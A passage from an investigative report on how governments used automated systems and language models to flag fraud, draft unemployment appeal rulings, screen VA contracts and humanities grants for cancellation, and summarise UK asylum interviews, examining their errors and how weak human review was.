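The department nevertheless counted a failure to reply as evidence of fraud in its estimates for the regular state programme, as Michigan's computer had done with unanswered questionnaires. It suspected $1.3 billion of fraud in the state programme, but the Legislative Analyst's Office thought the true figure could be as low as $100 million.

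Even if only a tenth of the contractor's flags were right, they would have been much better at finding fraud than the earlier manual checks, which were right once in 500 times. The comparison isn't quite fair, because PUA attracted far more fraud than the regular programme. The greater harm came from stopping payments before asking any questions. *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2021) suggests instead notifying people and giving them three weeks to verify their identity before suspending their accounts.

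A three-week grace period would also have let thieves keep collecting benefits. If 500,000 of the flagged claims were fraudulent and still active, the delay would have cost $450 million at the $300 weekly supplement then in force, plus the basic benefits. That is a large sum, though it assumes that every claim not confirmed as legitimate was fraudulent. The department could have reduced the loss by immediately suspending only the highest-scoring claims, and it had no good reason to suspend claims before notifying people.

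Legislators also received incomplete information. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that the department had disqualified nearly 2 million claims by January 2021, in addition to suspending 1.4 million. Yet its weekly reports to the legislature recorded only 705,000 disqualifications and denials up to June 2021, while the Legislative Analyst's Office counted at least 3.4 million. The department said it had interpreted the reporting requirement differently.

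### Payments that came back as debts

In April 2020, following federal guidance, California sped up payments by postponing some eligibility checks until after it had paid. The state auditor later pointed out that the department still had to decide whether those claimants were eligible. Many would have spent the money by then.

In July 2021, Bridge Michigan reported in a headline that 648,000 people in Michigan might have to repay benefits after the state changed its rules. By December 2023, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had waived more than $555 million in overpayments through 76,000 waivers, or about $7,300 each, according to its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023). It had also refunded more than $13 million and halted collections on claims filed since March 2020 while it dealt with protests and appeals. A court order required changes to its computer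 system to stop collections, which affected more than 1.8 million claimants.

A waiver means that the state won't ask for the money back, even if the person wasn't entitled to it. Nationally, states had identified $55.8 billion in overpayments by May 2023, and about $50 billion of this was not fraud. Some people had applied to the wrong programme or filled in a form incorrectly, and in other cases the state had calculated the wrong amount.

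Older errors came back too. Felicia Christian of Canton Township lost her teaching job in March 2020 and waited more than a month for the agency to find her eligible. It then began taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks for a debt from a 2015 fraud accusation, which her lawyers said judges had already cleared her of.

### Kansas rebuilds its system

Kansas had a more basic problem in 2020. Its 1970s computer system was available only 65% of the time, and careful human judgement can't help claimants when the office can't open their applications. Calls to the state's labour department jumped from 15,000 to 1.5 million a day.

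The state built a replacement in 29 months. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), which draws on reporting by Route Fifty, says that the new system runs 24 hours a day and that about 90% of people seeking help can get it online. The system transcribes calls and decides some claims automatically, while staff handle the claims that need judgement. New employees need two weeks of training instead of eight. PYMNTS calls the platform "AI-enabled", but automatic decisions don't necessarily involve AI, since Michigan's software made them with fixed rules.

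Most of these figures come from people involved in the project. The Kansas Department of Labor (2025) also promoted the system's speed and security when announcing its award from Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing to governments. More usefully, the Kansas Department of Labor (2026) reported that its contact centre was answering 100% of "estimated unique calls" each day. That is a great improvement for callers, though the centre achieved it in an ordinary spring, not during a surge.

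None of these figures measures how often the automatic decisions are right or how many go against the claimant. The new system has also made it easier to collect debts. In *KS Unemployment Insurance System Is Modernized*, the Kansas Department of Labor announced that it was sending 8,526 bills for overpayments it had previously notified people about by hand. If some of those earlier findings were wrong, the new system also makes it easier to bill people for money they do not owe.

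### Nevada's drafts for appeals

Nevada chose to use AI later in the process, after a claimant disputes a decision. Claims there rose from 20,000 a week to 200,000 in 2020, and by 2023 more than 40,000 appeals were waiting. Only a limited number of appeals referees, who need to know the law, could decide them. In 2024 the state's employment department agreed to buy a system from Google that uses a large language model to draft rulings.

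The referee still hears evidence from both sides, over Zoom. The software transcribes the hearing, reads the transcript and documents, searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, and drafts a decision with reasons. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the referee signs the draft if they agree with it and otherwise revises it, and the department investigates any discrepancy. These investigations should help the department find faults in the software, but they could also make revising a draft more trouble than signing it.

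Officials have given quite different figures for how long this takes. The rows below come, in order, from The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), and The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

| Date | Software's draft | Referee's check | Writing a decision without AI |
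|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 5 minutes | Not stated | 3 hours on average |
| May 2025 | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes | 15 minutes to a day |
| March 2026 | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes | 10 minutes to several hours |

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the state would save the time it hoped for only if the review was very cursory. By the 2026 figures, a decision that used to take three hours would take at most 35 minutes with the software, including a half-hour check, so Shah was too pessimistic about long cases. But a decision that used to take ten minutes would take at least 15.

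Carl Stanfield, the department's technology chief, defended the shorter check by pointing out that referees had attended the hearing and knew what to look for. That is an advantage over Michigan's staff, who often knew a claimant only from a file. But a hearing can last five hours, and a referee with five minutes can check the draft only against her memory of the evidence, because she doesn't have time to go back through the transcript.

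The state's contract requires referees or other staff to judge the software's decisions correct 90% of the time, and the department wants to do somewhat better. At that rate, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees caught 80 of them, 20 people or employers would still receive a wrong ruling. To know whether that is worse than before, the department would need to measure how often referees make mistakes on the same cases without the software.

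Mistakes at this stage are hard to undo. A claimant can go to court, but a Nevada court can't substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's, according to Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services. If the referee signs a ruling that contains a fact the software made up, a judge may have to accept that fact. In Michigan, claimants didn't get a person to look at what the computer had done until they appealed.

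### Results announced before the launch

By 2025 Nevada officials were describing the system as a success. Stanfield said in May that work that had taken referees hours "now takes five minutes", and that the backlog was "pretty much caught up". The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation claimed in an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), that it had cut decision times by up to 75% and significantly improved consistency and equity, but it gave no data. It also claimed to have exceeded timeliness benchmarks from the Department of Justice, probably meaning the Department of Labor.

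But in March 2026 the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and had not launched it. In some tests the tool had cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said that both problems were fixed and that getting accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought". The claims made about the tool in 2025 can therefore only have described tests, not faster decisions for claimants. The tool did not clear the backlog either, since Sewell had told Gizmodo in 2024 that the backlog was already below 5,000.

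The department has since begun using the tool, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). State senator Edgar Flores said lawmakers had heard of people who were denied benefits and couldn't reach a person during their appeal. He gave no numbers, and it isn't clear that the Google tool was responsible. Senator Dina Neal said nobody had reviewed where the system had failed or whether staff were trusting it too much. She wants to set standards for government AI in the legislative session that begins in February 2027, and says she will ask for an audit if agencies report that everything is fine.

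## US Department of Veterans Affairs: contracts flagged for cancellation by a language model, 2025

In March 2025, a software engineer on his second day at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the military, wrote a tool to screen the department's contracts. The tool sent the opening pages of each contract to a language model and asked whether the VA could cancel the contract. It flagged services that hospitals need to treat patients safely, though it didn't decide anyone's benefits.

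### Thirty days for 90,000 contracts

On 26 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14222, *Implementing the President's “Department of Government Efficiency” Cost Efficiency Initiative* (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the head of each federal agency 30 days, until 28 March, to review the agency's contracts and grants and to end or renegotiate them where appropriate. Agency heads had to consult their teams from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. During the review they could not normally appoint new contracting officers, the officials who can sign and end contracts.

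Sahil Lavingia joined DOGE's work at the VA on 17 March, 11 days before the deadline. He had founded a small e-commerce company but had no experience in government or health care and no formal training in AI. *DOGE Days*, his account of the job, says the department had over 90,000 active contracts, though the department's own figure is 76,000. Staff had been finding each contract's files and asking the people responsible whether it was necessary. Lavingia proposed using a script instead and finished a first version the next day with help from AI. He told ProPublica, which published an investigation of the tool in June 2025, that nobody could review so many contracts by hand in 30 days.

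A quick review by hand was possible, if disruptive, though not for a handful of people. Reviewing 90,000 contracts at half an hour each would take 45,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 260 people. The department had nearly 500,000 employees, some of whom already managed these contracts. The order also let agency heads exempt contracts in writing, so Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, could have reduced the number to review.

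### What the model read and what it was missing

The script worked like this:

1. It extracted the text of a contract and kept the first 10,000 characters.
2. It sent this passage to an OpenAI model and asked for basic facts, such as the vendor, the service and the total value.
3. It sent the same passage again and asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel.
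4. It compiled the results into a list for VA staff, with the munchable contracts at the top.

ProPublica equates 10,000 characters with about 2,500 words, though in ordinary English the figure is closer to 1,700. Either way, the model received only the first few pages of each contract, which contain little detail. Other OpenAI models could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract.

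ProPublica also published an analysis of the prompt, the written instructions to the model. The text of the prompt, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, sorted contracts mainly by their distance from a patient:

| Type of contract | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse | Not munchable |
| Necessary consultants whose work employees can't take over | Not munchable |
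| Anything "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care | Munchable |
| Work that employees could easily do, such as call centres or basic IT support | Munchable |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) | Munchable |

Long lists of exceptions and examples followed, and some of them conflicted. Lavingia told the model to spare the maintenance of critical medical equipment, but he listed "healthcare technology management," the term hospitals use for maintaining medical equipment, as munchable. He also listed support for the PACT Act, a 2022 law that expanded care for veterans exposed to toxic substances.

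The prompt contained nothing about how the VA operates, which contracts federal law requires, or which services a hospital depends on. The model flagged a core part of the department's own procurement system. It also flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that employees could easily do the work, but it had no information about whether any employees were available, and even the full text of the contracts could not have provided it. The VA had a hiring freeze at the time and was considering cutting as many as 83,000 jobs, according to Government Executive (2025).

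### Eleven hundred contracts worth $34 million each

The model assigned a value of $34 million to each of about 1,100 contracts, for a total of $37.4 billion. Some were worth as little as $35,000, so it had overstated their value nearly a thousandfold. Anyone who sorted the spreadsheet by value could have seen the same figure repeated.

The prompt made such mistakes likely. Lavingia asked for the "total contract value" without explaining how to recognise it among the other dollar amounts, and the model sometimes picked an irrelevant one. Some files were also outdated versions of the contract. ProPublica doesn't identify the source of the $34 million. One plausible source is the small-business size standard, a revenue limit that appears on the first page of a common federal contract form. That limit is $34 million for many computer and equipment-repair services.

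Lavingia didn't need a language model for this step, because public databases such as USASpending already held the correct values. He acknowledged the errors and said VA staff later corrected them.

### Ceiling lifts, internet access and audits

The yes-or-no judgements were harder to check than the dollar values. The model flagged contracts for internet service at VA offices on the grounds that connectivity was several layers removed from patient care. It flagged many audits, although the prompt included a long list of audits to keep. It also flagged one contract as administrative support even though it described the services as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing".

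Another contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model returned "not found" for every factual question about the contract, then labeled it munchable on the assumption that it was for administrative or similar services. Lavingia had allowed "not found" as an answer to factual questions, but he hadn't provided an option for contracts that the model couldn't judge.

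The prompt also included corrections based on earlier mistakes, all of which were instructions to flag more contracts. Lavingia thought they probably came from a session in which a DOGE colleague had complained that the script was "not being aggressive enough".

### How many contracts the department cancelled

The results ProPublica obtained listed more than 2,000 flagged contracts. By June 2025 its reporters had confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, another for analysing blood samples for a research project, and a third for tools to measure and improve nursing care.

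Much larger totals include cancellations that had nothing to do with the tool. The VA reported more than 445 terminated contracts to a Senate committee, according to the law firm PilieroMazza, and told ProPublica that it had ended nearly 600. ProPublica later reported that Democrats on the committee had counted 655. The department had already announced 585 cancellations in early March, about two weeks before Lavingia started work, in a statement that WeSalute reposted, so most of the cancellations probably came before the tool. The headline of GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) attributes more cancellations to the tool than the evidence supports.

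The department cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. The reporters had to look for cancellations on public contracting websites, so they may have missed some. But the department may have ended some of these contracts for reasons other than the model's flag.

### Who reviewed the list

The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed contracts several times before the department cancelled or reduced any. Lavingia also said that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The small number of confirmed cancellations somewhat supports these accounts, since approving the whole list would have ended about 2,000 contracts. But ProPublica reported less than three months after Lavingia wrote the tool, when decisions on other contracts may still have been pending.

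A shortlist could have made careful review practical. At two hours each, 2,000 contracts would take 4,000 hours, or about 23 people working for a month. It isn't known whether reviewers had that much time. Many employees told ProPublica that they couldn't tell who made the final decisions.

Reviews before Lavingia's arrival had been hurried. One employee recalled having a few hours to justify keeping a service, and an internal email limited justifications to 255 characters, or about 40 words. The VA said its 585 cancellations came from a "deliberative, multi-level review". Yet ABC News' *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities* cited sources and records showing that the department had begun reversing some cancellations one day after celebrating an estimated $2 billion in savings. The department also had fewer people to check contracts as 2025 went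 on. Its acquisition centres lost an average of 15% of their contracting officials that year, according to GAO figures in U.S. Medicine.

Lavingia later told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He wrote that DOGE had no direct authority and that agency heads let it take the blame for their unpopular decisions. DOGE dismissed him on 9 May, soon after he spoke to a magazine about his work. By then he had deployed a more finished version of the tool in the VA's cloud, and officials wouldn't say whether they would keep using it.

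### What Congress and auditors have learned

In a June 2025 letter, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's acting inspector general to review the mass cancellations (Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, 2025). According to ProPublica, they complained that the list of cancelled contracts the department gave them in May was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies". Without a reliable list, they could not tell which of the model's flags had led to cancellations.

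Federal auditors have since established more about DOGE's claimed savings than about the VA's tool. GAO found that DOGE needed to explain the methods and data limits behind its public list of savings. According to Defense News (2026), GAO also found that a military health contract DOGE listed as terminated had never ended. DOGE's entry put the contract's total value at roughly $1.83 billion. GAO's *DHS Contracts* (2026) concluded that the savings reported from cancelled Homeland Security contracts would not fully materialise, and noted that ending a contract early often costs the government money. That September report is the first in a series on DOGE's work with agencies, according to FedScoop (2026).

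### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A lawsuit produced a much fuller record of another DOGE project from the same month. In early 2025, staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and archives, rated existing grants by how closely they related to DEI and other subjects the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then wanted to find more grants to cancel. Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants, including ones staff had rated as unrelated, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications.

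According to Judge Colleen McMahon's ruling, ChatGPT answered yes for projects including old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, a Dutch colonial house in Albany and an edition of laws inscribed in ancient Rome (McMahon, 2026, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*). The wording of the question encouraged these answers, because almost any project about history or culture relates to diversity in some way.

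Fox wrote to Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, "We're getting pressure from the top on this". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations, but he asked Fox to spare grants whose explanations showed no connection to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE sent out termination letters under McDonald's name.

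DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. It had labelled 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI. Since DOGE cancelled about 97% of the grants, ChatGPT's answers probably mattered more as written reasons for ending grants than as a way to choose which ones survived.

At first the government gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more after the court ordered it to. On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination against particular viewpoints. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", and she found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed its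 answers. Her ruling did not forbid agencies to use ChatGPT, and the terminations would have been just as unlawful if Fox had written every explanation himself.

McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations but did not order it to pay out the grants immediately. The endowment has begun restoring them, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

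### A plausible answer about any text

Software that follows fixed rules needs data in a fixed form, and someone has to decide in advance what it should do when data is missing. The designers of Michigan's system had to write the rule that treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud. The VA's model generated arguments for flagging contracts it had no information about, in the same confident style as its other answers, although nobody had written a rule to flag them.

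Fixed rules also produce the same mistake every time, which is how lawyers in Michigan worked out what the rules were. A language model can follow an instruction in one case and fail to follow it in the next, and it generates a new reason for each. A reviewer who reads one sensible explanation learns little about whether the next will be sound.

The new tools were also quick and cheap to make. Lavingia had a working script in a day, while the states' claims systems were large projects. That left time for the kind of test that federal rules now require for high-impact AI, but neither his account nor ProPublica's describes a test set, a sample of contracts for which experts have already decided the right answers.

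The department could have tested the model's flags fairly easily. Experts could have judged 200 randomly chosen flagged contracts without seeing the model's explanations. At half an hour per contract, three people would have finished in less than a week. If they had rejected 60 of the flags, the department would have known that roughly 24% to 36% of all its flags were wrong. A second sample, of contracts the model hadn't flagged, would have shown what it was missing. A newer model that could read whole contracts would probably have done better on the dollar values, but the department would have needed the same test to check its judgements.

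The VA was also considering AI for decisions about veterans themselves. In March 2025 a senior official told DOGE in an email that the department received over 2 million disability claims a year and took 130 days on average to decide one. A small pilot had led to decisions on 3% of recent claims in under 30 days. The official wanted to raise that share to 30% and then higher, until only the most complex claims took more than a few days.

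## United Kingdom: language-model summaries in asylum decisions

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise its interviews with people seeking asylum. Unlike the model at the Department of Veterans Affairs, it doesn't recommend a decision. A caseworker decides whether the person can stay and still has the full transcript, but the tool saves time only if the caseworker spends less time reading it.

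### A queue that moved to the tribunal

In December 2022 Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, promised to clear the backlog of about 92,000 asylum claims made before 28 June that year by the end of 2023. He planned to double the number of caseworkers, but also to shorten guidance and reduce interviews and paperwork. From February 2023 the Home Office sent a questionnaire to people from five countries whose claims nearly always succeeded, including Syria and Afghanistan, and could grant them asylum without an interview. This was a sensible way to save time, but people had to reply in English within 20 working days, and the Home Office could eventually treat silence as withdrawal of the claim.

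By January 2024 only about 4,500 of these older claims were left. The share of sampled decisions that passed the Home Office's quality checks fell from 72% in 2022–23 to 52% in 2023–24. The target probably contributed to this, as did the large number of new caseworkers still learning the job.

Newer claims piled up in the meantime. Full Fact's *The UK asylum backlog* (2024) explains that a 2023 act barred the Home Office from granting permission to stay to many people who had arrived without permission, so the department left their claims undecided. When Labour took office in July 2024, nearly 119,000 people were waiting for a first decision. The new government restarted decisions and promised to stop housing asylum seekers in hotels, which had cost up to £9 million a day. The Home Office's *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts* (2026) puts the queue at 41,000 in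 November 2026, after officials decided 96,000 claims in a year.

Many of the people who left that queue have joined another one. *How many people are in the UK asylum system* gives the number of open asylum appeals as 6,319 in June 2022 and 87,450 in March 2026. It reached a record 90,341 in June, according to Jones (2026), in *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high*. The Home Office is making more decisions, and it is also refusing a larger share of claims. It granted 77% at the peak in 2023 and now grants 38%. For 96,000 decisions, that makes a large difference to the number of people with a reason to appeal:

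refusals at a 77% grant rate = 96,000 × 0.23 ≈ 22,000

refusals at a 38% grant rate = 96,000 × 0.62 ≈ 59,500

The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that the tribunal that hears immigration and asylum appeals closed 30% more cases in spring 2026 than a year earlier, but its open caseload grew by 48% over the year. The summary tool can't have caused most of this backlog, because the backlog was nearly as large before the tool had reached every caseworker.

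### Where the tools enter a caseworker's day

The Home Office has two tools, and a typical claim passes through them like this:

1. Before the interview, the caseworker can put questions about the claimant's country to the Asylum Policy Search tool. It works like a chatbot, finding and summarising passages from the Home Office's own notes on conditions there.
2. An official interviews the claimant and produces a transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. The claimant can correct it.
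3. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the transcript into a short summary. The claimant doesn't see this.
4. The caseworker goes back over the case, uses the search tool again and writes the decision.

The Home Office describes the summary as a way to learn or recall a case before deciding it in the usual way. Caseworkers who use the search tool must also open the full country note. The notes matter because a caseworker with an outdated picture of Syria, for example, could easily get a case wrong. EIN's *Asylum claims decline by 21% in year ending June 2026* (2026) reports that the grant rate for Syrians fell from 98% to 10% after the fall of the Assad government.

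*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that all caseworkers got the search tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. It says both tools run on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Deloitte used in its faulty review for the Australian government.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of each tool. Each pilot took place in two decision-making units, which the Home Office chose because they were available.

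| | Summary tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

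Caseworkers recorded their own times. The summary saved 23 minutes, or 32%, so caseworkers without it must have spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript, and those with it about 49. The search tool saved caseworkers 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while they wrote the decision.

Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They found that 9% were inaccurate or missing information, and removed them. This was a sensible precaution for a trial on real people, but it means the time savings and the caseworkers' feedback are based only on summaries that specialists had approved.

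Even so, 23% of users (six people, if all 26 respondents answered the question) weren't fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context in which half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. Either the specialists had missed a lot of errors or the caseworkers were counting smaller ones.

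The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result, presumably because they had to find the passage behind each statement themselves. The search tool did give references, and its users said it provided enough information for 82% of their queries. In the survey, 79% were confident that it represented the country notes accurately and 5% were not.

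### What the pilots couldn't detect

The Home Office reported that neither tool appeared to affect the quality of decisions. Its reviewers checked a sample from each group, and about the same share of each passed. They didn't attribute any of the failures in cases that used the summary tool to the tool itself. The Home Office didn't publish the sample sizes or pass rates.

A pilot this small could have detected only a very large effect. Suppose 20% of decisions normally fail the check. If reviewers had examined all 429 cases logged in the summary pilot, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the tool had raised the failure rate to about 34%. For the same chance of detecting a rise to 25%, they would have needed about 1,100 decisions in each group.

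The check also measures whether a decision meets the Home Office's internal standards, not whether it is correct. A refusal could meet those standards even if the person faces torture at home. To measure correctness, the Home Office could have asked experienced caseworkers to decide the same claims again from the full file, or followed the refusals through to appeal, but it did neither in the published evaluation.

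The evaluation also could not show whether the summaries worked equally well for everyone. Results for the most common nationality were similar with and without the tool, but there were too few cases to test for differences across all groups. The Home Office acknowledged most of these limits and recommended fixing the known faults before a full rollout and evaluating the tool fully afterwards.

### Errors at the scale of a year

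Live results look worse than those of the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 failed, or 22%. If officials picked the summaries at random, the overall failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%. The Home Office hasn't published its marking form, so a failure could be anything from a trivial slip to a missing account of torture.

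Open Rights Group says that experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. If these were the same 203 summaries, the tool produced about 68,000 in four months. At last year's pace, caseworkers would decide about half that many claims in the same period. Caseworkers may have generated several summaries for some claims, or the 0.3% and the 203 may come from different samples.

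The table applies these rates to a year in which the Home Office is assumed to decide 96,000 claims, each with one interview and one summary. (Some claims have no interview, so this slightly overstates the number of summaries.) The last two columns show how many faulty summaries would get past caseworkers, depending on how many they catch.

| Share of summaries with errors | Faulty summaries | Missed if caseworkers catch 90% | Missed if they catch half |
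|---|---|---|---|
| 9%, as in the pilot | 8,640 | 864 | 4,320 |
| 22%, as in the later checks | 21,300 | 2,130 | 10,600 |

Most of these errors wouldn't change the result. If one in 20 missed errors did change it, the tool would cause about 40 to 530 wrong decisions a year, some of them in the claimant's favour. Nobody knows where in this range the true number lies, because the Home Office hasn't published how often caseworkers catch the errors.

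The benefits are easier to estimate. If the pilot figures hold, the tools together save an hour per claim, or 96,000 hours a year. That equals the work of 60 full-time caseworkers at 1,600 hours a year each, with the summary tool accounting for 23 of the 60. The saving is useful, but it can't explain much of the fall in the queue, especially as the summary tool arrived so late.

Better checking of a sample would use only a small part of the time that the summary tool saves. If a specialist took 72 minutes to compare a summary with its transcript, checking a random 5% of the year's summaries would take 5,760 hours, about a sixth of the time saved. Checking all of them would take three times the time saved.

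### An omission leaves no trace

Suppose a claimant says on page 12 of her transcript that the police detained her after a protest. On page 38, in answer to a question about her children, she adds that officers came to the house again the week she fled. The summary includes the detention but not the visit, and the caseworker refuses the claim on the grounds that the police showed no further interest in her. The caseworker would have caught a wrong date by comparing the summary with the transcript, but has no reason to look for a visit the summary doesn't mention. Page references wouldn't help, because they only cover what the summary includes.

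Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* makes this objection, pointing out that any summary has to choose what to leave out. It adds that nobody knows how the errors vary with a claimant's nationality or language, or with the complexity of the case.

The government says that people still decide asylum claims. In April 2026 Alex Norris, a Home Office minister, told Parliament that caseworkers can't use the summary tool to decide a claim, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). A spokesperson later said that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information and "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

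This is a good answer if caseworkers read the whole transcript as carefully as before. Illingworth writes that the summary is what the decision-maker "actually reads", which goes further than the evidence, but the pilot gives some reason to worry. For a 50-page transcript, a drop from 72 minutes to 49 cuts the time per page from 86 seconds to 59. A caseworker who already knows the story may be able to read faster. She may also be skimming the parts that the summary didn't mention, which is where she would find an omission.

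The 11 caseworkers interviewed in the pilot said the summaries hadn't influenced their decisions, but that is a small sample, and people are poor judges of their own automation bias. Nevada's appeals referees at least sit through the hearing before they see the software's draft, whereas a UK caseworker may read the summary long after the interview or be new to the case. The Home Office could learn more by giving caseworkers old cases with important facts deliberately left out of the summaries and counting how often they notice.

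The best argument for the summary tool is that caseworkers also make mistakes without it. A caseworker who reads 50 pages at the end of a long day will forget some of what she read, and a summary might remind her of a fact she would otherwise have missed. The tool may well help in this way, but to show it, the Home Office would have to compare how often decisions are correct with and without the tool.

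### Legal objections and new tools

Campaigners objected as soon as the Home Office published the pilot results. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that in 2025 the legal campaign group Foxglove called for a halt to the rollout and asked for the summary tool's equality assessment, which the Home Office declined to provide.

In March 2026 lawyers commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that the Home Office was probably acting unlawfully. They stressed that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider", as EIN reported, and don't just index existing text. They thought the Home Office might be breaching its duty to consider equality, and also data protection law, because claimants can't correct errors in a summary of their own words. They also criticised it for not following the government's AI Playbook. The argument about correcting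 errors seems stronger than the one about the Playbook, which is guidance and not a statute. The lawyers' opinion is not a court ruling, and one side of the dispute paid for it.

The Home Office doesn't tell claimants when it has used AI in their case, which makes it hard for them to bring a challenge. It also hasn't entered either tool in the government's public register of algorithms or published the instructions it gives the model. In October 2026 Open Rights Group called on it to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. Officials did check a sample of the summaries, so the group overstates the problem when it says they have no quality assurance at all. But nobody seems to check a summary before the caseworker gets it.

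The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office, reported in 2025 that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools varied. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, but won't say whether the tools will be among them. The Home Office says it will publish updated evaluations.

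The government told Parliament in November 2025 that it was developing more tools for asylum casework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2025). Open Rights Group's *New report* describes AI spreading through the rest of the immigration system in "near total secrecy", with officials often citing national security when they refuse to release information.

Appeals will provide some evidence about the summaries, but slowly. They took nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, when the government announced plans for a time limit, according to EIN. At that pace, most people refused after the April 2026 rollout won't get a ruling until 2027. A judge who reads the whole transcript may find something the caseworker missed, but unless the Home Office discloses the summary, nobody at the hearing will know whether the software left it out. The government also plans to replace the tribunal with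 a new appeals body, which will make it harder to compare appeal results before and after the rollout.

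## US states: Medicaid work requirements and the January 2027 deadline

From 1 January 2027, US states must check whether millions of adults on Medicaid work, study or volunteer enough to keep their coverage. They must also check these people's eligibility twice a year instead of once. Most states are rushing to adapt their existing computer systems, and a few plan to use AI. Nebraska began eight months early, and its first results show people losing coverage over missing paperwork. Nothing published so far suggests that AI was the cause.

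### Eighty hours a month

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, applies the work requirement to adults aged 19 to 64 who get Medicaid through the Affordable Care Act. That 2010 law let states extend Medicaid to people with incomes up to 138% of the poverty line. About 18.5 million adults in 42 states and the District of Columbia may have to show that they comply, according to Governing's *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States* (2026).

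People subject to the requirement can meet it with 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, by studying at least half-time, or by combining these activities, according to CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. They can also qualify by earning $580 a month. That is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, so someone on $15 an hour earns enough in 39 hours. Income is much easier to check automatically than community service, because states already receive wage records but nobody keeps a database of volunteers.

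The law exempts parents of children under 14 and women who are pregnant or have recently given birth, according to *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*, from Georgetown University's research centre CCF. It also exempts people who are "medically frail", including those with a disability, an addiction or a serious or complex illness. A computer can easily work out a child's age, but not whether someone's illness stops them from working.

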